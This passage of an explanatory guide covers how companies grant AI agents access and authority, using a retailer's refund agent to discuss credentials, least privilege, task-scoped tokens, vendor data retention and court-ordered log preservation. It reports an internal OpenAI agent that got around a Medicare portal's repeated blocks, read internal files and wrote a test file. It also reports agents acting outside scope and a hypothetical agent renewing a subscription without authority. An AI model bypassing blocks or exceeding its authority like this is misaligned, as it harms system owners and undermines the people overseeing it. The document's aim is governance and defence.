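# What companies ask before giving AI agents access and authority

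## The decision a company makes when it deploys an AI agent

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out steps through tools, with some freedom over how to reach a goal. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. The tools let that output change something outside the conversation, such as a customer record or a bank balance. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed the teams behind 20 such systems, including one that prepares insurance approvals for clinicians, one that helps sales staff with customer care and one that helps engineers sort through software incidents.

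Before an agent can do work of this kind, somebody at the company has to grant it access and authority. Access is the technical ability to reach a system, usually through a credential such as a key or a token. Authority is permission to do a particular thing there on the company's behalf. An agent can easily have more access than authority, because a login that lets it look up a payment may also let it reverse one. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security officers from a company that itself sells models and agents, is mainly about this gap. The company has to decide which records the agent may use, which actions it may take, up to what limits and for how long. It has to decide again whenever it wants to extend these permissions, and OpenAI recommends a fresh review each time an agent gains tools, data, autonomy or a new place to run.

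Most companies have not reached this decision yet. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), an official survey with 9,251 responses, found that 19.2% of businesses had used AI in their products or services over the previous year, triple the share two years earlier. Of those businesses, 28.2% used "virtual agents or chat bots", which is about 5% of all businesses. Among businesses with 100 or more employees, the share is about 14%. The category includes programs that only answer questions as well as agents that act, so the share of companies whose agents can move money is presumably smaller. Larger businesses were also more likely to name cybersecurity or privacy as a barrier to using AI (30%, against 13.4% overall).

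### A retailer's agent, part by part

A hypothetical but typical online retailer wants an agent for customer service. The agent would read order and payment records, send email, and issue refunds of up to $200 without approval. It would handle 20,000 cases a month, so an error rate of 1% would mean 200 mishandled cases a month. If it issued a $200 refund in every case, the monthly total would be $4 million. Nobody expects that to happen, but the $200 limit alone allows it, and the total could be even higher if nothing prevents the agent from refunding the same order more than once.

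The model in this agent cannot open a database or send a message on its own. It also usually keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the surrounding software, called the harness, resends the whole conversation each time. The harness also supplies the model with instructions, context, tools and a place to run. The instructions include a system prompt, a standing text that sets out the agent's job and, here, the retailer's refund policy. OpenAI warns that isolating the agent depends on the environment in which the harness runs and the controls around it, not on the harness alone.

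A tool is one action that the harness offers to the model, with a name, a description and inputs to fill in. "Issue refund", for instance, needs an order number and an amount. A connector is the software that joins the harness to a particular company system and presents the credential. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to a model. One connector can carry many tools. The retailer's payment connector might offer a lookup, a refund and a change of stored card details, so someone has to review each tool separately instead of approving "the payment system" as a whole.

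Suppose a customer writes that a $48 kettle arrived cracked and that she wants her money back.

1. The message reaches the harness, which opens a case and assembles one long text from the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the customer's words. It sends this text to the model, typically on the model provider's servers.
2. The model returns a request in a fixed format, with no reply to the customer yet. The request is to run the order-lookup tool on her order number.
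3. The harness hands the request to the connector, which presents the retailer's credential to the order database and brings back the record: one kettle, $48, delivery three days ago.
4. The harness adds the record to the text and sends everything to the model again. This time the output is a request to refund $48.
5. The request arrives at the payment system. If the retailer has built a check there, the system compares the amount with the limit and looks for an earlier refund on the order before it releases the money.
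6. The confirmation goes back into the text, the model writes an apology, and the email tool sends it. The harness logs the steps and closes the case.

The model only produces a request, and other software either moves the money or refuses. If the $200 limit is written in the system prompt, the model will usually follow it, but if the limit is built into the payment system, it holds whatever the model produces. OpenAI advises companies to put controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, and to treat instructions as guidance only. The loop is also weak at its first step, where the customer's words and the retailer's instructions enter the model as parts of the same text.

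### Neither an employee nor ordinary software

Companies have long experience trusting people and programs, but neither kind of trust suits an agent well. In OpenAI's example, an employee checks an invoice against the purchase order and asks someone when it looks odd. Conventional software applies the rules its developers wrote and stops when an invoice falls outside them. An agent interprets the invoice and related letters, chooses which tools to use, and adapts when something is missing.

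Suppose the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and invoice processing depends on it. The employee recognizes that renewing would be a new commitment and refers it to someone more senior, while the software stops. The agent may infer that renewing serves its task, and pay. The supplier and the amount may both be within the rules, and every component may allow the payment, but the company then has a new commitment that nobody there decided to make.

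Employees also renew things they shouldn't, but a company has remedies when they do. A manager can ask an employee what she was thinking, warn her, retrain her or dismiss her, and knowing this beforehand affects how she works. An agent will also explain itself on request, but the explanation is more text from the model and may not reflect what led to the refund. The company can rewrite the agent's instructions, take away a tool or switch the agent off, but none of these is really equivalent to discipline. A careless clerk also mishandles only her own cases, whereas a flaw in the agent's configuration (everything that shapes its behaviour at a given moment, from the model's weights to its filters and tools) is present in all 20,000.

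With ordinary software, a company relies on steps fixed in the code. A developer can read the refund code, list its branches, test them and expect the same behaviour next month. An agent works out its steps in each case, partly from what the customer wrote, so a developer has no complete list of branches to test.

In practice developers close some of this gap by limiting what agents can do on their own. Pan and colleagues also surveyed practitioners about 86 agents in production or pilot use during 2025. Of these, 68% ran at most ten steps before a human intervened. Employees of the company made up 52% of the main users and outside customers 40%, and teams interviewed for the study often started with employees because mistakes do less harm there. Even when an agent served outside customers, a person typically made the final check of its output. The researchers recruited partly through their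 own networks and do not present the percentages as estimates of how common each practice is. Models have also improved a good deal since. Still, the retailer's deployment is bold by the standard of that group, since its agent writes to the public and moves money without a person checking first.

### The parties behind one refund

In the example, a model provider trains and runs the model behind the retailer's agent. An agent vendor builds a harness around the model and sells the result as a customer-service product. The retailer uses the agent and is responsible for it, which makes it the "deployer" under EU law. The customer deals with the retailer and may not know the other two firms exist. The retailer's regulators include the data protection authority and whoever enforces consumer law, and they will usually start any inquiry with the retailer because its name is on the email.

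The retailer has a contract with the agent vendor, and the vendor has one with the model provider. A provider's promise to delete data or give notice of a change therefore helps the retailer only if the vendor has passed it on. Other companies deal with fewer firms. A company with its own engineers may write the harness and rent the model directly, and some model providers sell finished agents, so the provider and the vendor are the same firm.

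Who does the security work depends on these arrangements. According to OpenAI, a company that runs its own agent manages the credentials, the access controls and the environment the agent runs in, while the provider operates the model and processes the data sent to it. If a supplier runs the platform and the harness, that supplier often becomes responsible for the infrastructure and for keeping clients' data separate. The company still decides who may use the agent, which data it can reach, what authority it has and when a person must approve its actions. OpenAI adds that whoever deployed the agent remains responsible for the outcome. As a model provider, OpenAI has an interest in saying so, and contracts and liability law may assign responsibility differently.

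### What the lawyer, the CISO and the CIO sign off

*More employees get AI tools, fewer rely on them at work* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports on a late 2025 Deloitte survey in which business and IT leaders described integration work, security reviews and compliance checks as central to moving from a pilot to real use. These jobs belong roughly to the chief information officer (CIO), the chief information security officer (CISO) and the lawyer, respectively.

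The lawyer signs off on the legal obligations and risks the company takes on by using the agent. Some come from the contract with the agent vendor, which covers what the vendor may do with customer data, how much warning it gives of changes, and what it pays if things go wrong. The rest come from the agent's dealings with outsiders. In the subscription example, a lawyer would object because the agent was able to pay but had no authority to make a contract. At the retailer, the same problem would arise if the agent emailed a customer a promise that isn't in the refund policy. The lawyer may also have to answer a regulator a year later, and so has reason to care about records well before any dispute.

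The chief information security officer (CISO) approves an agent's access. James Robinson, CISO at the security vendor Netskope, writes in Security Management's *3 Non-Negotiables for CISOs in the Agentic Era* that a company should know what every agent can reach, what identity it runs under and which decisions it may take. He also wants evidence to be available if something goes wrong, including the chain of instructions, the text given to the model and the permissions the agent used. Netskope sells products in this area, but his request is reasonable.

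OpenAI's checklist for CISOs also calls for an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers. This is more awkward for the retailer, which wants an agent that sends funds and contacts customers all day. A person who approved every refund and email would be doing much of the old job again. A limit inside the payment system is also an independent check, because it does not depend on the model. Emails are harder for the CISO to check, because it is much easier to write a rule that caps refunds than one that detects rash promises.

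The CIO approves the agent as a working part of the company's systems, and asks whether it connects to the order database without breaking anything, whether it does the job consistently, and who looks after it when the vendor changes the model. In The National's *UAE among global leaders in AI agent adoption, analysis shows* (2026), Kurt Muehmel, head of AI strategy at Dataiku, which sells an AI platform, advises companies to keep one inventory of every agent, whoever built it, name an owner for each, decide in advance who may stop it, and standardise how they test, change and retire agents.

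The CISO and the CIO are equally responsible for the inventory, and in a small company one person may do both jobs. The officers can also miss a risk when each reviews only part of the deployment. At the retailer, the CISO might approve the refund tool because of the $200 limit and the lawyer might approve the refund policy, but no one might check whether the agent applies the policy correctly.

Before the retailer switches the agent on, its officers have these questions to work through:

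1. Which records, actions and outside destinations can the agent reach, and how much harm could it still do with every control working?
2. What may the agent vendor and the model provider keep of the customers' data, and what may they use it for?
3. If the agent promises a customer something against the retailer's policy, does the promise bind the retailer?
4. Can a customer, or a stranger who plants text where the agent will read it, steer the agent into a refund? Can the agent itself manipulate customers?
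5. Why might an agent that passed its tests fail on live cases?
6. Can the model change while its name stays the same, and would the retailer notice?
7. What happens to 20,000 cases a month if the provider retires the model or withdraws access?
8. What must the retailer be able to explain to a regulator?
9. How much do the agent's logs, and the reasons it states, prove about why it acted?
10. When a mistake costs money, does the loss fall on the retailer, the agent vendor, the model provider or an insurer?
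11. How much evidence on all of this should the company have in hand before it grants access?

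## What the agent can reach inside the company's systems

Before the payment system refunds $48 for the cracked kettle, the retailer needs to address authentication, authorisation and task scope. Authentication establishes who is acting, in this case the refund agent and not somebody who has copied its key. Authorisation determines what the agent may do, for instance refund up to $200 on any order. Task scope is what this case needs, which is a single refund of at most $48 on one order.

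Most business systems check authentication and authorisation but have no field for task scope. As OpenAI puts it, "A runtime credential is not task authority." The systems hardly needed such a field for human users, because a clerk who could open every order would mostly open only the one she was working on. An agent mostly does the same, but over 20,000 cases a month even rare exceptions could add up. The usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving an identity only the access its task needs, for only as long as the task needs it. For an agent, this means narrowing authorisation to match task scope.

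### Working out the blast radius

OpenAI's guide compares deployments by three measures. The reachable surface is every system and record the agent can access, everything it can do there, and every place it can send something. The effective blast radius is the damage still possible when all enforced controls work. The maximum completed effect is the most serious result the agent can cause before someone or something independent of it has to make a new decision.

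The retailer's agent can read every order and payment record, because nobody knows in advance which customer will write. Its payment connector can also change stored card details, which its job doesn't require. The agent can email any address, and everything it reads also goes to the model provider's servers.

If the payment system enforces the $200 limit and refuses a second refund on the same order, it limits the size of each mistake but not how many the agent can make. The blast radius therefore still includes the $4 million a month that full refunds in every case would cost. That is also the maximum completed effect over a month, because the agent can move on to the next order without waiting for anyone else's decision.

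A limit on the daily total would reduce the possible loss. If legitimate refunds come to about $9,000 a day, the retailer could have the payment system stop the agent at $15,000 until a person has reviewed the refunds. Even if nobody reviewed them and the count reset each morning, the agent could pay out at most $450,000 in 30 days.

The same calculation doesn't work for email, because a single message containing another customer's address and purchases is already a disclosure, and nobody can recall it. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. A person who approves each reply controls what those replies disclose, but by then the agent has read the sensitive record and might send it out by another permitted route. The retailer can do better by limiting the email tool to the address on the customer's account, stripping card details from what the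 lookup returns, and removing the card-change tool, none of which an honest customer with a broken kettle would notice.

OpenAI also advises companies to test tools in combination, because a tool that reads sensitive data and one that sends messages may each look acceptable alone but could expose the data when used together. An update may also add a write action to a connector that was approved as read-only, so the guide recommends blocking any new action until its owner has reviewed it.

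### An employee's login or an identity of its own

How much the agent can reach depends largely on whose credential it uses. Some platforms give an agent its own account, but often the agent runs on a credential from the employee who built it. This may be an API key, a secret string that works as a password for programs, or an OAuth grant, the standing permission the employee creates by clicking "allow" when one service asks to use another. Employees can now build agents inside the sales and project tools they already have. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody’s watching how they use it* describes telemetry from the customers of Nudge Security, a vendor that tracks such tools. Among organisations with at least one agent, the median had seven, and about 44% had more than ten.

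Suppose a team leader in customer service sets up the refund agent with her own login. She can approve refunds above $200 and read staff files, so the agent can too, unless something else stops it. The payment log shows her name beside the agent's refunds as well as her own, so an investigator can't easily tell them apart. If she moves to marketing, the agent may keep its old access. If she resigns, closing her account will stop the agent's refunds, so there will be some pressure to leave it open for a while.

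An agent with its own identity appears in the log under its own name, and IT can cut it off without disrupting anyone's work. But a separate account doesn't automatically limit what the agent can reach. If the account has permission to do everything, the agent can reach at least as much as it could with the team leader's login. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott, who runs security at a vendor of data-access controls, is sceptical of sellers who suggest that managing an agent's identity is enough to secure it. He would ask them to show whether their product stops a properly authenticated agent from requesting data its task doesn't need, or only reports the request afterwards. His company has a stake in the answer, but it is a good test to run in a sales demonstration.

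OpenAI treats an agent's identity as a set of facts that includes the agent's software, the running copy that does the work, the task, and the person or system that started it. A single account name in a log covers only some of these facts.

Long-lived grants also create risk when the agent behaves as intended. Help Net Security's account of the Nudge report gives the 2025 Salesloft Drift breach as an example. Drift's AI chat tool held OAuth tokens from its customers, and attackers who got hold of these tokens could copy Salesforce data belonging to hundreds of companies. Such a token works for whoever holds it, so the attackers didn't have to trick an employee at each company. The retailer faces the same risk if its agent vendor stores standing tokens for all its clients. The retailer's CISO should ask where the vendor keeps the tokens, how long they last, and whether the retailer can cancel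 them without the vendor's help.

### Credentials that last for one refund

The alternative is to issue credentials for each task. OpenAI describes a general arrangement in which a task token is exchanged for narrower, short-lived credentials. For the kettle, this could work as follows.

1. The customer logs in and files her complaint. The retailer's token service issues a task token that names the agent's running copy, her account, the purpose and the limits: this order, at most $48, and 15 minutes.
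2. To look up the order, the harness sends the task token to the token service and requests a credential for the order database. The service checks that the task is still open and that the request falls within its limits. It returns a token that can read this one order for two minutes.
3. The connector presents the token, and the order database checks it and returns the record.
4. For the refund, the harness has to go back to the token service, because the payment system doesn't accept the lookup token. The new token is good for one refund of up to $48 on this order.
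5. The payment system checks the token and then applies its own rules about the $200 limit, earlier refunds and the daily total.
6. When the case closes, the token service issues nothing more for this task, and the tokens already in circulation lapse within minutes.

The model receives none of these tokens. OpenAI recommends keeping credentials out of the text the model works on, which also prevents anyone from persuading the model to repeat one. A thief who copied the lookup token could see one customer's order for two minutes, whereas the connector's standing key would have given access to the whole database.

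The limits on a token have to come from something the model can't write to, such as the customer's login and the case system. If the token service copies the order number from the model's request instead, a model that names the wrong order will get a narrow token for that order. Narrow tokens also don't help against a customer who lies about the kettle, since the refund she wants is within scope. Many older systems accept only a single standing key. A company can put a gateway in front of such a system to hold the key and check each request, but the gateway then needs careful protection too.

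An agent may also delegate part of a task. Suppose the customer attaches a photograph, and the refund agent hands it to a sub-agent that judges whether the damage looks real. The token service issues the sub-agent a token under its own identity, tied to the same case, with permission to read that one photograph but not to issue refunds or send email. When the sub-agent returns its opinion, its token expires, and the refund agent continues with the permissions it already had. Scott likewise argues that an agent delegating a task shouldn't be able to pass on all its permissions.

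He also worries that if each agent in a chain logs in as a general service account, the security team may find only that "a service account" opened a sensitive file, with nothing to connect the access to the employee or customer who started the work. Each token in the chain should therefore carry a reference to the original request. If a survey by Gravitee (2026), which sells agent management software, is roughly right, this is already a practical problem. Of 900 technology leaders in the US and UK, 97% said they run agents that call other agents, and only 27% define who is accountable across the chain.

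Chains of agents also complicate an emergency. OpenAI points out that stopping an agent and revoking its authority are separate operations. A sub-agent may still hold a valid token after someone ends the main task, and work already under way may continue after someone cancels the credential. The retailer should rehearse both operations before launch.

No finished standard covers all of this for agents. OpenAI's guide cites an AI Agent Standards Initiative at NIST, the US standards institute, and a summary of public responses on agent security by NIST's AI centre, CAISI. A company can follow work at that stage but can't be certified against it. Kasselman and colleagues have a draft on agent authentication and authorisation at the IETF, the body that maintains OAuth and many other internet protocols. The draft had reached version 03 by August 2026, but it is an individual draft, which the guide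 labels a work in progress and not an IETF standard. A vendor that claims to follow "the IETF standard for agent identity" should have to say which document it means. OAuth, including the exchange of one token for another, has been standardised for years, so the retailer can ask for the steps above without waiting for either body.

### Should an agent see whatever its user may see?

Many companies start with the rule that an agent may see whatever the employee it works for may see. The rule is easy to explain and uses existing permissions, but those permissions often don't match what the company wants people to know.

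Suppose the retailer gives its staff an assistant that searches company files with each employee's own access rights. Years ago, somebody saved a salary spreadsheet in a folder open to everyone, but few people have opened it because few browse old folders. When an employee asks what team leaders earn, the assistant finds the spreadsheet and answers in seconds. The employee already had permission to read the file, which had been protected only by being hard to find.

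Aggregation is harder to fix because each permission may be correct on its own. An employee may be allowed to see the travel calendar, the list of supplier payments and the meeting-room bookings. Together, these might show that the retailer is about to buy a competitor. She could have worked this out herself if she had a free week and a reason to look, but an agent can do it while answering an unrelated question. Each source's owner approved access to that source, but nobody approved the combination. Scott says agents may see connections that humans overlook, and he concludes that an agent should be treated as a lower-trust identity than the person using it.

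Limiting an agent's access also has a drawback. An assistant that can't open what its user can open will seem broken to her, and she may turn to one that nobody controls. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, quotes a manager at a Canadian healthcare company who uploads business information to an AI app despite understanding the security implications, and who thinks that blocking access doesn't work. It seems best to give the agent fewer rights than its user by default, with a quick way to ask for more, up to the user's own. The company should also clean up its open folders before it connects a search agent to them.

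Sometimes an agent has more rights than the person it is working for. This can lead to what security engineers call the confused deputy problem, in which a trusted program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has less. For example, a refund agent can read every order, while a customer can read only his own. Suppose a customer sends in his neighbour's order number and asks where the parcel went. The database lets the agent look up the order, and the agent's reply gives away the neighbour's address. This can happen without prompt injection, a separate danger in which someone hides instructions in a message.

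The task token helps here because it carries the customer's account. If the order database checks that account as well as the agent's identity, it will refuse to release the neighbour's order even if the model accepts the request. When an agent serves several employees, the company needs the same check on each request. It should also keep the agent's stored notes separate for each employee, or information from an answer to a manager could later appear in an answer to a trainee.

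### Systems that belong to someone else

A customer or employee can allow an agent to act for her, but she can't always authorise it to enter another party's system. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon said it had not authorised the assistant, even if its customers had. In March 2026 a federal judge in California barred Perplexity from using the assistant in customers' Amazon accounts. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the judge relied on the earlier case *Facebook v. Power Ventures* and found "strong evidence" for Amazon's claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking statute.

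On 4 August the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals vacated that order. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the decision depended on who had accessed Amazon's computers, and the panel found that the user had, with the assistant as her tool. Much depended on the technical design, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. The browser runs on the user's machine and sends screenshots to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions and never contact Amazon's directly. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the appeals court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block Perplexity and left the August ruling in place.

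The panel held that Amazon was unlikely to win an anti-hacking claim against Perplexity on these facts, and it sent the case back to the lower court. It did not hold that a customer's consent replaces Amazon's. Cooley notes that tort claims and contract claims, including those over terms of service, remain open. The result under the same statutes might also be different for an agent with more autonomy, or for one whose maker's servers connect directly to the website.

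The retailer's agent could easily be of that kind. Suppose it logs in to a parcel carrier's website with the retailer's account to check whether the kettle arrived. Under the panel's reasoning, the retailer, as the user, would probably be the party that "accesses" the carrier's system, so the ruling would give it little protection if the carrier objects. If the agent runs on the vendor's servers and they connect directly to the carrier, the vendor may have a legal problem too. The lawyer should read the carrier's terms on automated access or ask the carrier for a connection intended for it.

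An agent can also enter a system that nobody gave it access to. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, says the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the site had repeatedly blocked the agent, which "found a way around those blocks". The agent had no private account or password for the portal. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and wrote a small test file to the server.

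The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. But discovery was slow. According to Information Age's timeline, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August but didn't email the responsible agency until 10 September, 12 weeks after the event. The agency noticed the email the next day. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

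A list of the agent's credentials would not have shown that it could reach this portal. An agent that has open internet access and can compose its own requests can reach whatever others have left badly defended. The refund agent is much safer if its harness offers only a few fixed tools and its network blocks every destination that isn't on an approved list. The case can't show how often a commercial agent with normal safeguards would do the same, but it gives the CISO a strong reason to ask for the list of approved network destinations as well as the list of permissions.

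### What companies know about their own agents

Several surveys from 2026 asked how well companies control their agents' access, and nearly all come from firms with something to sell. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* names no sponsor but quotes a vice-president of Illumio, a security vendor. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports on research that the analyst firm EMA compiled for Cequence Security. Okta, which published *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), sells identity software. With Gravitee's survey, these let us compare what respondents claim in general with what they claim when asked narrower questions.

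| Survey | Respondents | Sponsor | General claim | Narrower claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help Net Security | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | Not named; Illumio quoted | 84% have visibility into how AI systems access data and systems | 49% can see and audit every action an agent takes |
| Mascellino, on EMA | 202 technology and security leaders | Cequence Security | 94% are at least somewhat confident that agents hold no more access than they need | 32.7% provision agents with least privilege |
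| Okta | 306 CISOs and other security executives | Okta | 47% are confident they can identify all their agents | 26% can revoke an agent's access within minutes |
| Gravitee | 900 technology leaders, US and UK | Gravitee | 29% are "very prepared" for an agent incident | 6% can revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour |

The gap between 84% and 49% is the most useful result, because the same people answered both questions. "Visibility" can mean a dashboard that lists which tools connect to which systems. Auditing every action means being able to establish, for example, which agent refunded an order, when, and under what authority. More than a third of the respondents apparently have something like the dashboard without the audit. Reconstructing events from the logs afterwards is a further difficulty.

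The surveys agree much less with one another. Gravitee finds that 17% of organisations give each agent its own identity, while in EMA's survey 54.5% say they require and enforce unique identities for all agents. Okta finds that 26% can revoke access within minutes, but Gravitee finds that only 6% can do it within an hour. The samples and wording differ, but probably not enough to explain gaps this large. A board paper shouldn't quote any single figure as the true rate. A company that wants to know where it stands would learn more by timing how long it takes to cut off one of its own agents.

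In EMA's survey, 65% of enterprises had seen an agent act outside its intended scope, and 29% reported measurable impact on the organisation. In the survey that Help Net Security covers, about a quarter of respondents had seen an agent connect to a system without security approval. Similar shares had seen an agent access data it shouldn't have or start an unapproved action. EMA also found that companies had paused or dropped about 30% of their agent pilots, but many of those agents still had credentials and production access.

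About a quarter of the respondents in Help Net Security's article named explicitly defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls for AI, the smallest share for any control. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio attributes this to teams not wanting to disrupt an agent that has just become useful. They plan to restrict it once they understand it better, but in his experience they rarely do. He suggests starting with the agent that can reach the data whose loss would harm the company most, writing down the three or four things it needs to do, and blocking everything else. For the retailer's agent, the list would be reading the order of the customer who is writing, refunding it up to the limit, and replying to the address on her account.

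## What the vendor may keep and use of the company's data

Even an agent restricted to one customer's order has to send that order to the model provider. Buyers tend to ask the vendor whether it trains on their data, but training is only one of four things that can happen to the order.

Processing means using the text to produce an answer, which the provider can't avoid. Retention means keeping a copy afterwards. Review means a safety program or one of the provider's employees examines the text. Training means using the text to adjust a model's weights, so it may influence answers given to other companies. A provider could keep the kettle order for 30 days and let an employee read it without breaking a promise never to train on it.

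Business terms generally bar vendors from training on a company's data without its permission. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, OpenAI has not trained on data sent through its API, the interface through which other software calls a model, since March 2023 unless the customer opts in. OpenAI (2026) makes the same default commitment for its business versions of ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promises in *API and data retention* never to train on retained data without express permission. In their 2025 terms, Google (for the paid Gemini API) and Microsoft (for OpenAI models on Azure) also ruled out training without permission. Google kept prompts for 55 days to monitor abuse, and Microsoft kept them for up to 30. The terms for consumer accounts often allow training.

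Retention varies much more, mostly according to which functions the company uses.

| | OpenAI API | Anthropic API |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and responses, standard setting | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs; one main interface also stores responses for at least 30 days by default | 30 days |
| Agents run on the provider's platform | Stored state remains until deletion; no zero retention | Transcripts remain until deletion; no zero retention |
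| Uploaded files | Until deletion or a set expiry date; no zero retention | Until deletion or a set expiry date; no zero retention |
| Third-party connectors | The third party's own policy applies | Standard retention for the built-in MCP connector; no zero retention |
| Exceptions even under zero retention | Images flagged as possible child abuse material | Flagged content, for up to two years; legal requirements |

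### What "zero data retention" covers

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider stores no prompts or responses after it has returned the answer. Companies have to apply for it, and it covers only particular functions. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, it covers the basic call that sends text and gets text back, but not agents hosted on the provider's platform, which need stored state to resume their work.

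The retailer could therefore have ZDR in its contract and still have data retained because a developer used an ineligible function. Anthropic's API accepts such requests and applies the function's own retention period. For customers under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, the API rejects most ineligible requests. A retailer without that safeguard should have the harness allow only the functions its lawyer has approved.

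OpenAI also offers Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps customer content out of the abuse logs, with rare exceptions for images and files. It leaves stored conversations and other saved state in place. A vendor that says it has "opted out of logging" may have only this setting. A provider can still keep some data under zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic, for example, retains the results of its safety classifiers, the programs that check traffic for misuse, even when it doesn't keep the text they checked.

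ZDR has become harder to get for the most capable models. Since June 2026 Anthropic has required 30 days' retention for what it calls Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* adds Fable 5.2 to the list in November. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse shows up only across many requests, for example when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt hoping that one gets through. By default no employee can read the retained text. If an automated system flags it, a small group of approved reviewers may read it, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

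Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's approach. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) described Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across a customer's requests and send OpenAI only the type and severity of a problem. The text stays in storage that the customer controls. However, OpenAI's documentation lets the company withdraw zero data retention from specific customers for particular models after written notice. In cases of severe risk, its staff may then read flagged content.

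Anthropic has since announced a similar system in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Monitoring data can stay in the customer's own cloud account, and alerts go to the customer's staff. Until the system is ready, eligible customers may use the Fable models with zero data retention for their "own internal business applications", so an agent that writes to the public may not qualify. If the retailer buys its agent from a vendor, its eligibility also depends on whether the vendor has agreed terms with Anthropic that extend the option to clients.

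In both systems the text still exists, but on the customer's side. This improves confidentiality, though the retailer now has to secure those records, delete them on time, and produce them if a court asks.

### Where one customer's record goes

Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle attaches a photograph to her message. After the refund, copies of her data could remain in at least these places:

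1. The retailer's case system has her message and photograph, and its order database has the purchase. The retailer controls both.
2. The agent vendor's harness has probably logged every step. The model provider's retention promises don't apply to these logs. If the vendor exports them to a monitoring service, that service has a copy too.
3. The model provider has received three requests, each containing the conversation so far. Under OpenAI's standard setting, the abuse logs could contain her message three times and her order record twice. A temporary cache on the provider's processors can last up to 24 hours.
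4. If the harness uploaded the photograph as a separate file, it remains with the provider until someone deletes it or a preset expiry date arrives.
5. Any outside service that a connector called, such as a parcel carrier, keeps what it received under its own terms. For apps connected to ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) disclaim responsibility for data once it has reached the other company.
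6. The agent's memory may contain a note about her complaint. Anthropic's memory tool saves such notes in the customer's own environment, so whoever runs the harness decides how long they last.
7. The email service has the apology, and so does the customer.
8. An employee may have pasted the case into ChatGPT for help with a reply. OpenAI saves business chats indefinitely by default, and the owner of an Enterprise workspace can shorten this to no less than 90 days.

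If the customer asks the retailer to erase her data, EU law normally gives the retailer a month to respond. The provider's 30-day logs may be deleted automatically in that time, but the uploaded photograph, the memory note and the employee's chat will remain until someone deletes them. The retailer needs a way to find them by customer or case number, and it should test this with an invented customer before launch. It can also create fewer copies, for instance by sending the photograph inside the request instead of uploading it separately.

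### When a court orders the provider to keep logs

Retention promises normally contain an exception for legal requirements. Many customers saw this exception as a formality until *The New York Times v. OpenAI*, a copyright case in which the newspaper wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had produced. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered ordinary API traffic and consumer chats, including those that users had deleted themselves. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero data retention.

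Most of the companies and individuals whose logs were saved were not parties to the lawsuit. OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue preserving logs from some accounts that the newspaper had identified.

The parties had a separate dispute over production, the handover of logs to the other side. In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified consumer conversations. OpenAI objected that nearly all of them were irrelevant to the case and proposed to search for the relevant ones instead. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. The sample contained no business or API data, so OpenAI had to preserve a retailer's API logs in 2025 but did not have to give them to the newspaper.

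Zero data retention (ZDR) gave protection here, though a future court could order something different. The lawyer should also ask the vendor for notice of legal demands for the company's data. In its standard data processing addendum, OpenAI (2025) agrees to tell customers, where the law allows, about binding disclosure requests from law enforcement. That wording doesn't obviously cover an order won by a private litigant such as a newspaper.

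The retailer may have to preserve logs for its own lawsuits. In US federal courts, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to keep relevant electronic records. If a customer waits six weeks before threatening to sue over a refund, the provider has probably deleted its logs, which it keeps for 30 days, and under ZDR it never kept any. The retailer therefore needs its own record of each case, and someone who can suspend routine deletion in its own systems and at the agent vendor.

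### Does legal privilege survive?

Attorney-client privilege protects what a client and a lawyer tell each other in confidence so that the client can get legal advice. The refund agent's exchanges with customers don't qualify. But a manager might ask an internal assistant whether the retailer's refund policy is lawful, and the other side in a lawsuit might later demand that conversation.

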